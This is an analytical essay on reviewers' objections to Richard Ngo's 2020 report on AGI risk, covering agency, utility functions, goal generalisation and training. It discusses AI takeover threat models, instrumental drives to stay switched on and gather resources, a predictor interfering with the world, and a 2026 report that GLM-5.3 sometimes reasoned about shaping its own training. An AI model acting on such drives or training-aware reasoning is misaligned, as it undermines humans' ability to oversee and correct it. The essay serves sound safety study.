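# Reviewers' Objections to Ngo's "AGI Safety from First Principles" and His Replies

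## The report, its reviewers and the argument they tested

*AGI safety from first principles* (2020) is a report by Richard Ngo on why artificial general intelligence (AGI) might pose an existential threat to humanity. Ngo uses "AGI" to mean an AI that generalises well enough to match humans on a wide range of tasks. He had been a research engineer at DeepMind and was moving to a PhD at Cambridge when he began posting the report on 28 September 2020 on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making advanced AI safe. He had already shown a draft to other people in the field, and in November he published many of their comments, with his answers, as *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020; the Commentary). Filan later interviewed him about the report in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022).

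Ngo wrote the report in response to what he called, in his blog post *What is past, and passing, and to come?* (2020), "an appalling lack of clear explanations" of what might go wrong and why. He thought the early work of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky was less relevant to modern machine learning, and the recent work was scattered and brief. He first meant to summarise other people's arguments, but gradually shifted towards presenting his own views. Some of the reviewers were people whose ideas he was reworking, which partly explains why so much of the discussion is about whether he had restated a familiar idea well or changed it.

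### The four premises

Ngo calls his central argument the "second species" argument. Intelligence lets humans run complex societies and use advanced technology, which is how they came to control the world more than any other species. AIs will eventually do better than humans at those tasks. If they do not want to obey humans, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth and lose its chance of a worthwhile future.

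Ngo admits that this version is loose. The report's introduction replaces it with four premises and the qualification that there is "a significant chance" that all four come true without a concerted effort to prevent it.

1. People will build AIs much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will be misaligned with ours, in that they will aim at outcomes we would not want, at the expense of the ones we do.
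4. AIs of this kind will, once developed, gain control of humanity's future.

Each of the report's four middle parts defends one premise, and the conclusion needs them all. If the first is false, AIs have no general advantage at the work humans do to keep control. If the second is false, extremely capable systems may answer questions and follow instructions without having goals of their own. If the third is false, powerful agents exist but use their power more or less as people would wish. The part on goals and agency even allows that a highly agentic AI whose goal was to stay subordinate to humans might never seek influence. If only the fourth is false, misaligned superintelligent agents exist but humans still keep control.

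AI could do harm even if a premise of the second species argument were false. Ngo mostly leaves aside the possibility that AIs gain power without aiming for it, for example because people hand it to them. He also leaves aside misuse and what he calls structural changes, such as a shift in cybersecurity from defence to attack. He gives little credence to arguments for long-term structural harm until someone has explored them more thoroughly.

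The report's conclusion ranks the premises by how confident Ngo is in them: the first, then the fourth, then the third, then the second, "in each case conditional on all the previous claims". In symbols:

P(1) ≥ P(4 | 1, 2, 3) ≥ P(3 | 1, 2) ≥ P(2 | 1)

The probability that all four premises hold is the product of these four terms. Ngo does not assign numbers to them. If, for illustration, premises 1 to 4 had conditional probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the product would be about 0.30, well below any single term. Ngo is least confident in the claim about agency, and whatever the true values, the product cannot exceed that claim's conditional probability, P(2 | 1).

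Ngo's ranking of the fourth premise assumes that superintelligent, misaligned agents with large-scale goals already exist. He claims that humans would then lose control fairly easily, not that an AI takeover is more probable than the arrival of agents with large-scale goals. Someone who finds takeover far-fetched may therefore agree with him about premise 4 but doubt premise 2 or 3.

Ngo acknowledges that his arguments about the goals of AGIs "might have been too reliant on anthropomorphism". He replies that nobody knows how to reason about generally intelligent systems without some anthropomorphism. People expect AGI to matter because human history shows what intelligence can do when combined with a relentless drive to survive and thrive. So a forecast of what AGIs will do has to include a view of what will motivate them.

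This is a good reason to ask what would motivate AIs, but a much weaker reason to expect their motivations to resemble those of humans. Ngo notes in the part on goals and agency that evolution gave people a direct appetite for power, so it is hard to say how much of human influence-seeking comes from reasoning about what power is useful for. Humanity also took over the planet without anyone planning over centuries, as many individuals each extended their reach a little with a slightly better tool or a slightly longer journey. That history therefore does not show that AIs will pursue large-scale plans, which premise 2 requires. Ngo's wording nonetheless became firmer. *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* (Ngo, 2022) argues that without substantial action AGIs will "likely" pursue goals that are very undesirable to humans.

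### The draft, the reviewers and the record

The reviewers commented on the draft in the margins of a Google Doc. When Ngo published the report, he said he planned to post the most useful comments once he had asked permission. In the Commentary he copied out what he describes as most of the substantive threads, and he warned that some comments may concern passages "that didn't make it into the public version". GreaterWrong (2020), an alternative interface to the discussion site LessWrong, lists the Commentary under 23 November 2020, eight weeks after the first part of the report. A later LessWrong post with almost the same title is by a different author, who responds to quotations from the published text. It contains none of the reviewers' threads.

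Eleven reviewers matter most for what follows. William MacAskill, a philosopher and a founder of the effective altruism movement, worked at Oxford, as did Ben Garfinkel and Max Daniel, both at the Future of Humanity Institute. Buck Shlegeris and Evan Hubinger were at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Paul Christiano was at OpenAI, and MIRI's newsletter later listed him among the safety researchers who had left OpenAI. Adam Gleave was a doctoral student at Berkeley. Rohin Shah worked at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI until he joined DeepMind that autumn. Daniel Kokotajlo worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that aims to prevent extreme suffering. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, funded research on existential risk, and Matthew Graves wrote on LessWrong under the name Vaniver.

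Almost all of these reviewers already took the risk seriously, so their objections tend to dispute steps in the argument rather than its conclusion. Shah, for example, called the published report a good "updated case" for AI risk in his Alignment Newsletter. He said that he would have made somewhat different points, but judged Ngo's sufficient to show that humanity has work to do. The absence of objections to a step is therefore weak evidence that a determined sceptic would accept it.

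The draft is not public, so nobody outside the original circle can compare it with the report to see what the comments changed. The remaining evidence is what Ngo said in a thread that he would do, the lines of the draft that the Commentary quotes, and the published report. A revision counts as documented when Ngo announced a change and the published text contains it. Announcements need checking because people do not always make the changes they promise. If a quoted line has merely disappeared or been reworded, the comment beside it may be the cause, but Ngo may equally have cut the line for length or changed it for another reader, so any link to the comment should be labelled as an inference. Often the firmest finding is that Ngo kept a line a reviewer attacked, since it appears word for word in the report.

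Ngo posted the section on alignment on 1 October 2020 and rewrote it in the middle of that month, after the public had begun to respond. An improvement in that section might therefore answer a comment on either the draft or the published version, and readers cannot tell which from the wording alone.

### MacAskill's two claims

In his main comment, MacAskill accepted most of the argument but questioned its usefulness. He worried that the draft focused on something "not really where the controversy lies", though he added that his view might be idiosyncratic.

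Claim 1 is that if technology keeps advancing, history will eventually become mainly the story of what AI systems do, and that the result will probably not be what the reader wants, because of either the systems' goals or how they interact. MacAskill found this "pretty uncontroversial" and thought it was enough by itself to justify far more attention to AI than the world was giving it.

Claim 2 adds that the transition will be fast and will come within our lifetime, and that people alive now can affect how it goes, with very long-lasting results. In the classic versions, a single AI also ends up with more power than all other agents combined. The last addition is that the right response is to make sure AI systems have the same goals as their designers. MacAskill considered all of these additions controversial. He thought they were what mattered to someone choosing between causes, in particular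 a longtermist, who gives great weight to effects on the far future. Such a person can accept Claim 1 in full and still work on something else.

Ngo agreed that he could fairly be described as defending Claim 1, but said the claim was more open to dispute than MacAskill supposed. He gave four reasons why people reject it. Some do not picture AI systems as having goals that could easily differ from their users' goals. Some expect humans to keep enough power for human choices to still matter most, even if a few AIs have goals we dislike. Others think it will be easy to give AIs the goals we want. Others expect an outcome that nobody exactly chose but that falls within an acceptable range, as our society might seem to our great-great-grandparents.

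The first three of these contradict premises 2, 4 and 3, respectively. The last accepts that the future will differ from what we want but not that the difference is a disaster, so the argument needs a clearer account of what "misaligned" means. None of the four contradicts premise 1, which fits Ngo's ranking. The list partly answers MacAskill by showing that Claim 1 has opponents worth arguing with, but it doesn't address his point about priorities, because even if Claim 1 were proved, people still wouldn't know what to work on.

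Ngo may also have conceded too much in accepting the label. Claim 1 is true if humans lose control of history through the interaction of many systems, none of which had control as a goal. The second species argument is narrower because it needs agents that pursue goals, so Claim 1 could be true even if premise 2 is false. The argument is also broader than the other claim, since it needs no date and no single dominant AI. MacAskill had suggested that Ngo might be arguing for something between the two claims, and this describes the published report better than Ngo's own reply does.

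Ngo defended some of the additions in Claim 2 more strongly than others. On the date, he deferred to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that was then investigating the question at length. On speed, he pointed to some arguments in the draft but said he did not want his case to depend on a very fast transition. Consistent with that, the published report's conclusion lists the speed of AI development among the factors that affect whether misaligned AGIs gain control, along with the transparency of the systems, the constraints on their deployment and how well humans cooperate. The report also does not rely on there being a single AI. Ngo expects interactions among many AGIs to be important on the way from human-level AI to superintelligence.

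MacAskill had also called it controversial that people alive now can affect how the transition goes. The published report partly answers this. Ngo assumes that effort could help when he writes "without a concerted effort to prevent it", and people might try to influence all the factors just listed. He also sketches a plan, which he lists among the report's more novel claims. The plan is to build AGIs that try to do what humans want and that are better than humans at research on safety and governance. Until then, people would improve the odds by coordinating to deploy transparent systems under constraints. But this sketch gives little reason to think that the plan would succeed, or that work done decades early would make much difference to it. The plan may already have been in the draft MacAskill read, so it isn't clear whether his comment prompted it.

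The conclusion borrows an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Suppose a message from space announced that aliens would land on Earth within the next century. Even if people had doubts about the message and the aliens' intentions, humanity should put a lot of effort into making the landing go well. This is a persuasive argument about the stakes, but it includes a date and assumes that preparation helps, which are two of the things MacAskill had asked Ngo to defend.

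The report's own materials support a better argument. If losing control to misaligned AIs would be permanent, then preventing it would have permanent effects. This would meet the "very long-lasting" part of MacAskill's demand with little further argument, provided that a later AI does not take over instead. The argument still lacks evidence that present work changes the probability of losing control. Ngo's closing request is consistent with that gap, since he asks for serious effort to understand the arguments, how strong they are, and "what we might be able to do about them".

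## Objections to the definitions of general AI, agency and misalignment

Several reviewers thought that the key terms in Ngo's argument were not defined well enough to support it. Premise 1 of *AGI safety from first principles* relies on a notion of general intelligence, premise 2 on agency, and premise 3 on misalignment. Each notion is open to dispute even if the other two are sound.

### General intelligence and the job of CEO

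Ngo starts from the AI researcher Shane Legg's definition of intelligence as the ability to do well on a broad range of cognitive tasks. An AI could gain that ability in two ways. In the task-based approach, developers optimise a system for each task separately, much as people had to design each application of electricity. In the generalisation-based approach, a system handles new tasks with little or no task-specific training by drawing on earlier experience. Ngo's example in 2020 was GPT-2, a language model that learned to predict the next word of a text and then beat specialised systems on many other language tasks.

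Ngo expects the task-based approach to work well where data is plentiful. It should produce superhuman self-driving cars first, and it may automate most tasks in medicine, law and mathematics. Running a company is harder to train for directly, because setting strategy, hiring people and writing speeches all depend on the firm's industry, size, culture, competitors and governments. Nobody can simulate all of that at scale, and there are very few CEOs to learn from, while reinforcement learning often needs billions of training steps for much simpler tasks. Human CEOs manage by reusing skills they gained through evolution and childhood for other purposes, and Ngo concludes that AI CEOs will have to do the same.

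Shlegeris and Graves asked whose effort counts as "training". A newly hired CEO may spend months learning about the firm. If an AI did this by reading the company's files, its developers would have done no task-specific training, but the AI would have done a lot. The definition works only if it counts the developers' effort. The CEO example also needs this reading, because it depends on the scarcity of data that developers could collect in advance. Ngo admits a related difficulty in the report. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, trained against itself and then played humans, which could count as one task or two. He therefore treats the two approaches as ends of a spectrum.

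Gleave's objection was more serious. He described narrow AIs that quickly train other narrow AIs, so that together they can do almost any job although no single system generalises. If the AIs that do the training can work out what an unfamiliar job requires and build a competent system from little data, the collection generalises even if its members don't, and it is hard to see why the boundary of the "system" should matter to Ngo's argument. If each new AI still needs its own large dataset, the CEO problem remains and the other AIs only save labour. Ngo added a clause to the report to allow for such help. He now wrote that a "herculean research and engineering effort, assisted by other task-based AIs" might train an AI CEO directly, though he expected general AIs to arrive well before that.

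AI systems now do much of the work of building AI, as Gleave imagined. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which estimates how much of its research its own model, Claude, carries out. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development and operates fully autonomously in none of it. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a tree with 378 categories at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people and AIs carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the degree of automation on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. The share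 that Claude led had been under 1% in February.

This is AI building AI, but the builder is one general model working across hundreds of kinds of task. Ngo was therefore closer than Gleave on the order of events. The figure is weaker evidence about why events happened in that order, because it measures who leads the work, not how Claude learned to do it. Programming also has plenty of data and results that are easy to check, so it is the sort of field where Ngo thought direct training would succeed. An AI that ran a company well would be a better test of his claim.

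Garfinkel doubted that "human-level intelligence" can be one-dimensional. If an AI is far ahead of people at some tasks and behind at others, there may be no moment when it reaches human level. Claude's uneven share of Anthropic's research illustrates the problem. Ngo defines AGI as human-level performance on a wide range of tasks, which avoids a single scale but doesn't specify how wide the range must be. He told Filan in 2022 that this definition was not very precise. His threshold for superintelligence is clearer, because it requires an AI to do better than all of humanity could by coordinating globally without other advanced AI.

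Premise 1 can hold despite this vagueness, because it only requires that AI eventually surpass people at everything relevant to keeping control, in whatever order. The order matters more for premise 4. Humans will be in a much better position if AIs become excellent at safety research before deception than if the reverse happens, and the phrase "human-level AI" hides this difference.

### Six traits of agency

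A system might be able to do all these tasks without having any goals. To describe what else it would need, Ngo lists six traits, which together make up what he calls goal-directed agency:

- **Self-awareness:** it understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
- **Planning:** it considers a wide range of possible sequences of behaviour, including long ones.
- **Consequentialism:** it chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes.
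- **Scale:** its choices are sensitive to effects that are far away or a long time off.
- **Coherence:** its parts work together to carry out the one plan it judges best.
- **Flexibility:** it adapts its plans as circumstances change.

Every trait comes in degrees, and Ngo offers the list as a starting point rather than a complete definition. A calculator probably has none of the traits. A GPS navigator is slightly consequentialist because it reroutes drivers around congestion. A system that answers questions could be highly intelligent and still lack planning or consequentialism, so premise 2 doesn't follow from premise 1. Ngo therefore needs a separate argument that training will produce agents with most of the traits.

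Ngo drew up his own list because he found the existing accounts of agency inadequate. His reviewers disagreed most about the oldest and most mathematical of those accounts.

### What utility functions rule out

A utility function gives each outcome a number. If an action leads to outcome *i* with probability pᵢ, its expected utility is the sum of pᵢU(i) over all the outcomes, and an expected utility maximiser picks the action with the highest sum. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem that connects this rule to preferences. Take an agent that chooses between lotteries, meaning assignments of probabilities to outcomes, and suppose that its preferences meet four conditions:

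- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, it prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- **Independence:** mixing both A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't reverse its preference between them.

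Then there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Many people in AI safety took this as a reason to model any sufficiently intelligent AI as a maximiser. Ngo objects in the report that "practically any behaviour can be described as maximising some utility function", so the framework doesn't constrain what we should expect from powerful AGIs.

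The proof of that is short. Let a policy π be a rule that picks an action after every possible history of the world so far. Now score complete histories as follows:

U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one that π picks, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows π is certain to score 1, and no history scores more than 1, so π is optimal, whatever policy it is. Suppose a robot can only twitch left or right, and does so twice. The possible histories are LL, LR, RL and RR. If the robot's policy is to twitch left and then right, it perfectly maximises a function that scores LR as 1 and the rest as 0. Similar functions can be built for the other three. Katja Grace uses a similar example in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, where a creature twitching on the ground maximises a function that rewards it for whatever it actually does.

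One might respond by banning such functions and letting utility depend only on the state of the world at a given time. Ngo had considered this before he wrote the report. He imagined a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If the traveller's preferences are about where to be, they are circular and violate transitivity. If they are about whole journeys, the traveller may simply like round trips. The ban would count the traveller as irrational, as most people would want, but it would also exclude sensible goals. For example, an author may hope that at least one person will read her book every year for a thousand years. Her goal is about a history, since the state of the world at any single moment need not show whether she succeeded.

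Shlegeris thought that utility functions constrain our expectations more than Ngo allowed, and he appealed to the "basic AI drives" described by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In 2008, Omohundro had argued that AIs with very different goals would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and keep their goals from changing, because doing so helps with almost any goal. This is an early version of instrumental convergence. For example, suppose an agent can switch itself off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which lets it reach any of three others. If we draw a utility for each of the four outcomes at random from the same continuous distribution, each is equally likely to have the highest utility, so staying on is the best choice with probability 3/4. If staying on gave access to 99 outcomes, the probability would be 0.99.

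Garfinkel answered that a claim about most utility functions is not a constraint, and Shlegeris rightly changed his mind. A constraint would rule some behaviour out, whereas the toy case shows at most that some behaviour is optimal for few of the functions one might draw. The 3/4 figure also depends on how one draws the functions, and developers train an AI rather than drawing its goals at random. Training might favour the unusual functions or the usual ones, so without some account of it, we can infer very little from the proportion about any AI that people will build.

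Graves made a better argument for the framework by asking which designs function well rather than which behaviour is possible. The traveller who cares only about location is $150 poorer and back where he started, and a developer who saw an AI lose money this way would try to fix it. Grace likewise argues that there is a force towards goal-directed behaviour, even if no theorem guarantees that AIs will end up there. But the behaviour only needs fixing if somebody counts it as a loss, and not every violation of the four conditions leads to one. An agent with incomplete preferences can protect itself by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already turned down. So the pressure Graves identified is real, but it depends on what developers and AIs already care about, and it may leave AIs well short of having a full utility function.

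Tallinn contrasted a bitcoin miner with a simple hasher. Both compute hashes, which are strings of digits that a fixed rule produces from some input. The hasher returns the hash of the input it is given. The miner tries inputs until it finds a hash below a target value, for which the bitcoin network pays a reward. Either machine can be described with a utility function, but the miner's is short and helps an observer predict that the miner will keep going after a million failed hashes, while the hasher's only restates its program.

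The contrast shows that "maximiser" can be a meaningful description, at least in the sense that it fits some machines much better than others. Shah replied, correctly, that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't establish which kind of machine AGI will be. This is the crux of the dispute. Everyone in the thread could agree that an AGI built like the miner would be worrying, but the theorem gives no reason to expect one.

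The drives argument therefore still holds, but only conditionally. If an AI cares about the state of the world over long periods, plans far ahead and looks for the best option instead of an adequate one, then ordinary means-end reasoning is enough to show that it has reason to stay switched on and gather resources. But these conditions include most of Ngo's six traits. Discussing the published report with a reader, Ngo gave the example of someone who wants a coffee. Ordering ten would raise the chance of getting one by perhaps 1%, but people don't do it because they think of the goal as "get a coffee", not "ensure that I have coffee with maximum probability". An AI might treat all its goals like that. In the same exchange, he conceded that "large-scale" was perhaps a bad word for what he meant, since it depends on how an agent thinks about a goal as well as on the goal itself.

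Omohundro's drives can't support premise 2 because they presuppose it. They help later in the argument by explaining why agents with large-scale goals would want power.

### Search, lookup tables and behaviour

If a utility function can be fitted to any behaviour, perhaps a definition of agency should refer to the system's internal workings. Hubinger and his co-authors had proposed such a definition in their paper on learned optimisation. They call a system an optimiser if it is "internally searching through a search space" for options that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A mesa-optimiser is an optimiser that arises through training. Developers optimise a neural network, and the network itself turns out to search for ways to achieve some objective, which may differ from the one they intended.

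Gleave raised the case of a lookup table, which stores an action for every situation. A table filled with a strong chess engine's moves would play exactly as the engine does, but without searching. The engine is an optimiser under Hubinger's definition and the table isn't, but they are the same under any definition based only on behaviour. Such a table is unlikely in practice. With ten possible observations at each step, it would need about 10³⁰ rows to cover thirty steps, so a real AI that copes with unfamiliar situations must compute its actions somehow, though not necessarily by search.

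Ngo rejects purely behavioural definitions mainly because of bounded rationality. A system can pursue a goal badly, as a weak chess player does when trying to win. An observer who inferred goals only from results would conclude that a player who lost had wanted to lose. Ngo makes a related complaint about the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of predicting a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. The stance works well for people and familiar machines because we already know roughly what their goals are likely to be, but we don't know this for a trillion-parameter neural network.

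Ngo doesn't accept Hubinger's definition either. He asks what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly, and he objects that the definition puts gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network during training, in the same class as a human who plans. His own six traits describe cognition more specifically but have a similar problem, because an agent that judges plans by their outcomes must somehow represent the value of those outcomes. When a reader pressed him on this, Ngo agreed that his approach relied on the values of choices being represented and added, "Idk how much of an improvement this is."

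Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) have since made one part of the question measurable. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* tested how far language models use their abilities to pursue a goal they are given. It estimated each model's abilities from subtasks, then compared its performance on the full task with the performance those abilities should allow. Most models fell short. This partly addresses Ngo's worry about bounded rationality, since it distinguishes a model that lacks an ability from one that has it but doesn't fully use it. It doesn't settle his dispute with Hubinger, because the researchers supplied the goal. The test therefore can't show what a model would pursue on its own, and Gleave's table could get a perfect score.

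### Whose goals count

Premise 3 compares an AI's goals with ours. MacAskill objected that "human goals" doesn't refer to anything, because people want different and often incompatible things, so there is no single set of goals for an AI to share or oppose. Tallinn replied to him, and Ngo promised to add a criterion to the text.

The published report defines alignment relative to a particular person. Ngo adopts Christiano's notion of intent alignment, on which an AI is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He defines misalignment separately, saying that an AI is misaligned with a human if that human, knowing its intentions, would want it not to do what it is trying to do. In his argument, Ngo considers AIs that are clearly misaligned with most humans. Given the October rewrite, MacAskill's comment may not be the only reason for this wording.

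This mostly answers the objection. People who disagree about politics, religion and how to live can still agree that they don't want an AI to kill them or take away their say in the future, and Ngo needs only that kind of agreement. Under his definition, an AI that pursues something its operator doesn't care about is neither aligned nor misaligned. An AI that causes harm by misunderstanding an instruction isn't misaligned, because the definition concerns what the AI is trying to do.

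However, the word "trying" makes sense only for systems with goals, so whatever is unclear about agency is also unclear about misalignment. Ngo's definition also has no threshold of severity. An AI is misaligned whether it is trying to do something most people would mildly dislike or trying to exterminate them. This second problem matters more to the sceptics Ngo described to MacAskill, who expect a future that nobody chose but that most people could live with. To get from premise 3 to an existential threat, Ngo has to show that training is likely to produce goals closer to extermination than to something people would mildly dislike.

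## Objections from how AI systems are trained

In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo argues that whether AIs will have agency depends on how they are trained. He writes that agency is "not just an emergent property of highly intelligent systems" but a set of capabilities that won't arise unless training selects for them. Training selects for a trait when having it raises the system's score.

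### Selection for agency and Moravec's paradox

In the Commentary, Ngo distinguished AIs that compete with one another, a single AI that builds things, and an AI that only processes information. The published report explains why these should turn out differently. A competitor gains by considering more plans than its rivals, over longer periods, and by changing its plans when a rival responds. An agent alone in a complex world also does better if it thinks ahead. A system that only answers questions has much less to gain from planning. Ngo could imagine language models that answer questions no human can answer and still have none of his six traits of agency. He compared them to the human visual system, which does very useful processing without being very goal-directed.

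Ngo didn't conclude that AGI would be like this. He expected that if several training methods work, economic pressure would favour the ones that produce the most agentic AIs, because an AI that can work out for itself how to achieve a broad goal is worth more to its users.

Ngo supported this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that the skills humans find most complex are often the easiest for AIs, and vice versa. The usual explanation is that evolution refined sight and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so they feel effortless to us despite being very complicated, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard. Ngo extended the paradox to motivation, arguing that goals and desires are also deeply ingrained in us, so it may be easier to build an AI that does scientific research than one that wants things.

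Shlegeris and Shah objected to this argument, and Shah compared HalfCheetah with Go. HalfCheetah is a standard test in which an AI learns to make a simulated two-legged body run. In this comparison, learning to move takes less training than learning the board game. A common algorithm can find a fast gait within a few million time steps, whereas AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program, played 4.9 million whole games against itself in its first three days of training.

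Gleave partly defended the paradox. It has some merit, since HalfCheetah is a simplified two-dimensional simulation of a body whose joint angles the AI can read exactly, while a real robot has to deal with cameras, friction and worn parts.

Moravec's paradox doesn't much support Ngo's argument about goals. A roundworm finds food with about 300 neurons, so simple goal-directed behaviour can't be very hard to build. Ngo's argument depends on a more elaborate kind, with plans that run for years. Evolution produced that late, so by the logic of the paradox it should be one of the easier things for an AI to learn. Ngo nonetheless kept the argument in the published report as "one piece of supporting evidence".

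Ngo had a better argument available in his September 2021 write-up, *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*. There he started from the fact that AIs had met several "grand challenges", such as chess, with far less generality than people had expected them to need. This is direct evidence that an AI can have one impressive ability without the others that accompany it in humans, and the argument doesn't depend on how old the abilities are.

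### Code and mathematics before agents?

Ngo also said in the Commentary that he would be surprised if a language model wrote good code and did good maths before agentic AGI existed. This prediction is hard to reconcile with his use of Moravec's paradox, because if research is easier to automate than pursuing goals, the code and maths should come first.

The advances in coding and mathematics have now happened. Anthropic estimates that Claude leads about a quarter of the company's AI research and development, which it could hardly do without writing good code. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

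People can reasonably disagree about whether such systems count as agentic AGI, and so about whether Ngo should be surprised. It is harder to say whether his underlying claim was right, because developers now train the systems that do this work to act, so they are no longer pure language models in the sense of 2020. *GLM-5* (2026) describes reinforcement learning methods that let a Chinese model learn from "diverse, long-horizon interactions". For its successor, GLM-5.3, the company Z.ai used a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces in which the model attempts tasks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

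The economic pressure Ngo described has arrived, and so has selection for agency. As a result, nobody has run the experiment that would settle his dispute with Shlegeris and Shah, which is to bring a model to the same level in mathematics by text prediction alone and then see how many of the six traits it has. Earlier models trained only to predict text could write short programs, which shows that some of the skill needs no training as an agent, but not how much skill text prediction alone can produce.

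### A system trained only to predict

Kokotajlo thought even the pure predictor was dangerous. He argued that selection for good predictions would eventually produce a predictor that seizes control of the world to make it predictable.

A toy case shows why someone might think so. Suppose a system forecasts a coin toss every day and receives a penalty of −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the actual result. With a fair coin, the best forecast is ½, which gives a penalty of 1 bit per toss, and no amount of intelligence will lower that. A system that got somebody to swap in a two-headed coin could forecast heads with certainty and receive no penalty, so the best possible score goes to a system that interferes.

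Ngo replied that this isn't enough, because one must show that training would instil the motive to interfere. The reply is a strong one. A language model typically learns from an archive *D* of existing text, and training adjusts its parameters θ to reduce

L(θ) = the average of −log p_θ(x) over the texts x in D.

The model's outputs cannot change the training data, *D*. Two predictors that make the same forecasts get the same score, even if one has the goal of conquering the world, so training does not favour that goal.

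Even when a model's predictions affect later data, ordinary gradient descent only moves the model towards the data it has seen and gives it no credit for having altered them. But developers who deployed several predictors, compared their records and kept the best would unintentionally reward interference. Kokotajlo's claim about what happens "eventually" therefore depends on this kind of selection, and further gradient descent would not be enough.

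Ngo also distinguished predicting from understanding. A system that wants its predictions to come true has a reason to simplify the world, whereas one that wants to understand the world as it is would defeat its purpose by simplifying it. Kokotajlo conceded part of the case. A reader of the published Commentary later objected that some worlds are also easier to understand than others, so a system that wanted understanding might still prefer a simple one. This objection holds only if the goal is to understand whatever world there happens to be, rather than this one in particular. We can therefore rely on the distinction only if we know quite precisely what the system wants. Ngo's point about motives is more secure, because it applies before the system wants anything.

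Ngo has since moved some way towards Kokotajlo's view. In the first version of his 2022 paper, he wrote that GPT-3, which was trained only to predict text, might have learned to represent outcomes such as a coherent paragraph, give them values and choose its words accordingly. He added that it was "far from clear" that avoiding reinforcement learning would make a big difference to alignment. A note in the later version, which he wrote with Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann, describes predictive models whose forecasts help to bring about the predicted outcome, or change what users believe and so the data for the next round of training. The three call such effects small at present and expect them to grow.

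### How a small goal might become a large one

Premise 2 requires large-scale goals as well as agency, and no developer can train an AI on tasks that last a century and span the world. Ngo answers that goals learned on a small scale will generalise to a larger one. His example in the Commentary is the wish to be the most important person in the tribe, which for most of human history was a few dozen people. Someone with the same wish today may try to become important to millions, although evolution never selected anyone for that.

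Kokotajlo explained the growth by simplicity. A goal is simpler to specify without limits on its scope, and training tends to find simple solutions. Suppose, for illustration, that each extra bit needed to describe a goal halves the chance that training finds it. If the clause "but only within this simulation" takes ten bits, the unlimited goal starts out 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely. Data from inside the simulation can't reduce that ratio, because both goals lead to the same behaviour there.

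The argument's weak point is its assumption that limiting a goal requires an extra clause. Ngo's coffee drinker, who doesn't order ten cups to be sure of getting one, is a counterexample. He orders one cup because his idea of the task never included ordering extras, not because he is applying a safety rule. For a mind that thinks like this, the limited goal takes fewer bits to specify than the same goal pursued "at any cost".

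Shah used "generalise" in a neutral sense, for whatever a system does in situations it hasn't met before. In that sense, an AI whose goals stay small has generalised just as much as one whose goals expand, so Ngo can't infer expansion from generalisation alone and has to give a separate reason to expect it. In Ngo's example, an AI gets a reward whenever it solves a maths problem, and during training it can only think. It may come to want to solve problems by thinking, or to solve them by any means possible. The report says that expansion is "likely", but Ngo told a reader of the published version that he was "pretty uncertain" which kind of goal would arise by default. In that reply he gave up a good deal of confidence in premise 2, and the published text doesn't reflect the change.

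In the later paper, Ngo and his co-authors replace the tribe with "our local peers" and note that people now seek approval from strangers on social media. They also replace "large-scale" with "broadly-scoped", and adopt an argument like Kokotajlo's that "follow instructions" may be simpler to represent than "follow instructions in English". As some evidence, they cite InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English but which also followed them in French. This is expansion of scope in a real network, but across languages, and it was welcome. It doesn't show that a goal expands as readily from one afternoon to a decade, which they assume.

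*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) offers newer evidence that bears more directly on time. While reading transcripts of routine evaluations at Apollo Research, a company that tests AIs for deception, Højmark and Newman noticed that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions would shape future models. For instance, it considered that a bad action now might be reinforced and become more common later. Nobody had tried to elicit this reasoning, and the test environments didn't mention training. The goals the model was protecting appeared to be ones it thought its developers wanted.

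This is a concern with effects beyond the task at hand, which is part of what Ngo meant by scale. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that it developed during reinforcement learning, out of elaborate reasoning about how to get rewards. If they are right, training on limited tasks can produce wider concerns. But the model behaved this way only occasionally, and it may have picked up the idea from what people have written about AI training. Its written reasoning is also an uncertain guide to its goals. OpenAI found that by the end of one of its reinforcement learning runs, such reasoning had become so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was in training.

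### Short-sighted training and continued training

If goals can expand over time, developers might try to reward only the short term. Christiano and Hubinger both took up this idea, myopic training, in the Commentary. In ordinary reinforcement learning an agent learns to maximise a discounted sum of rewards,

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

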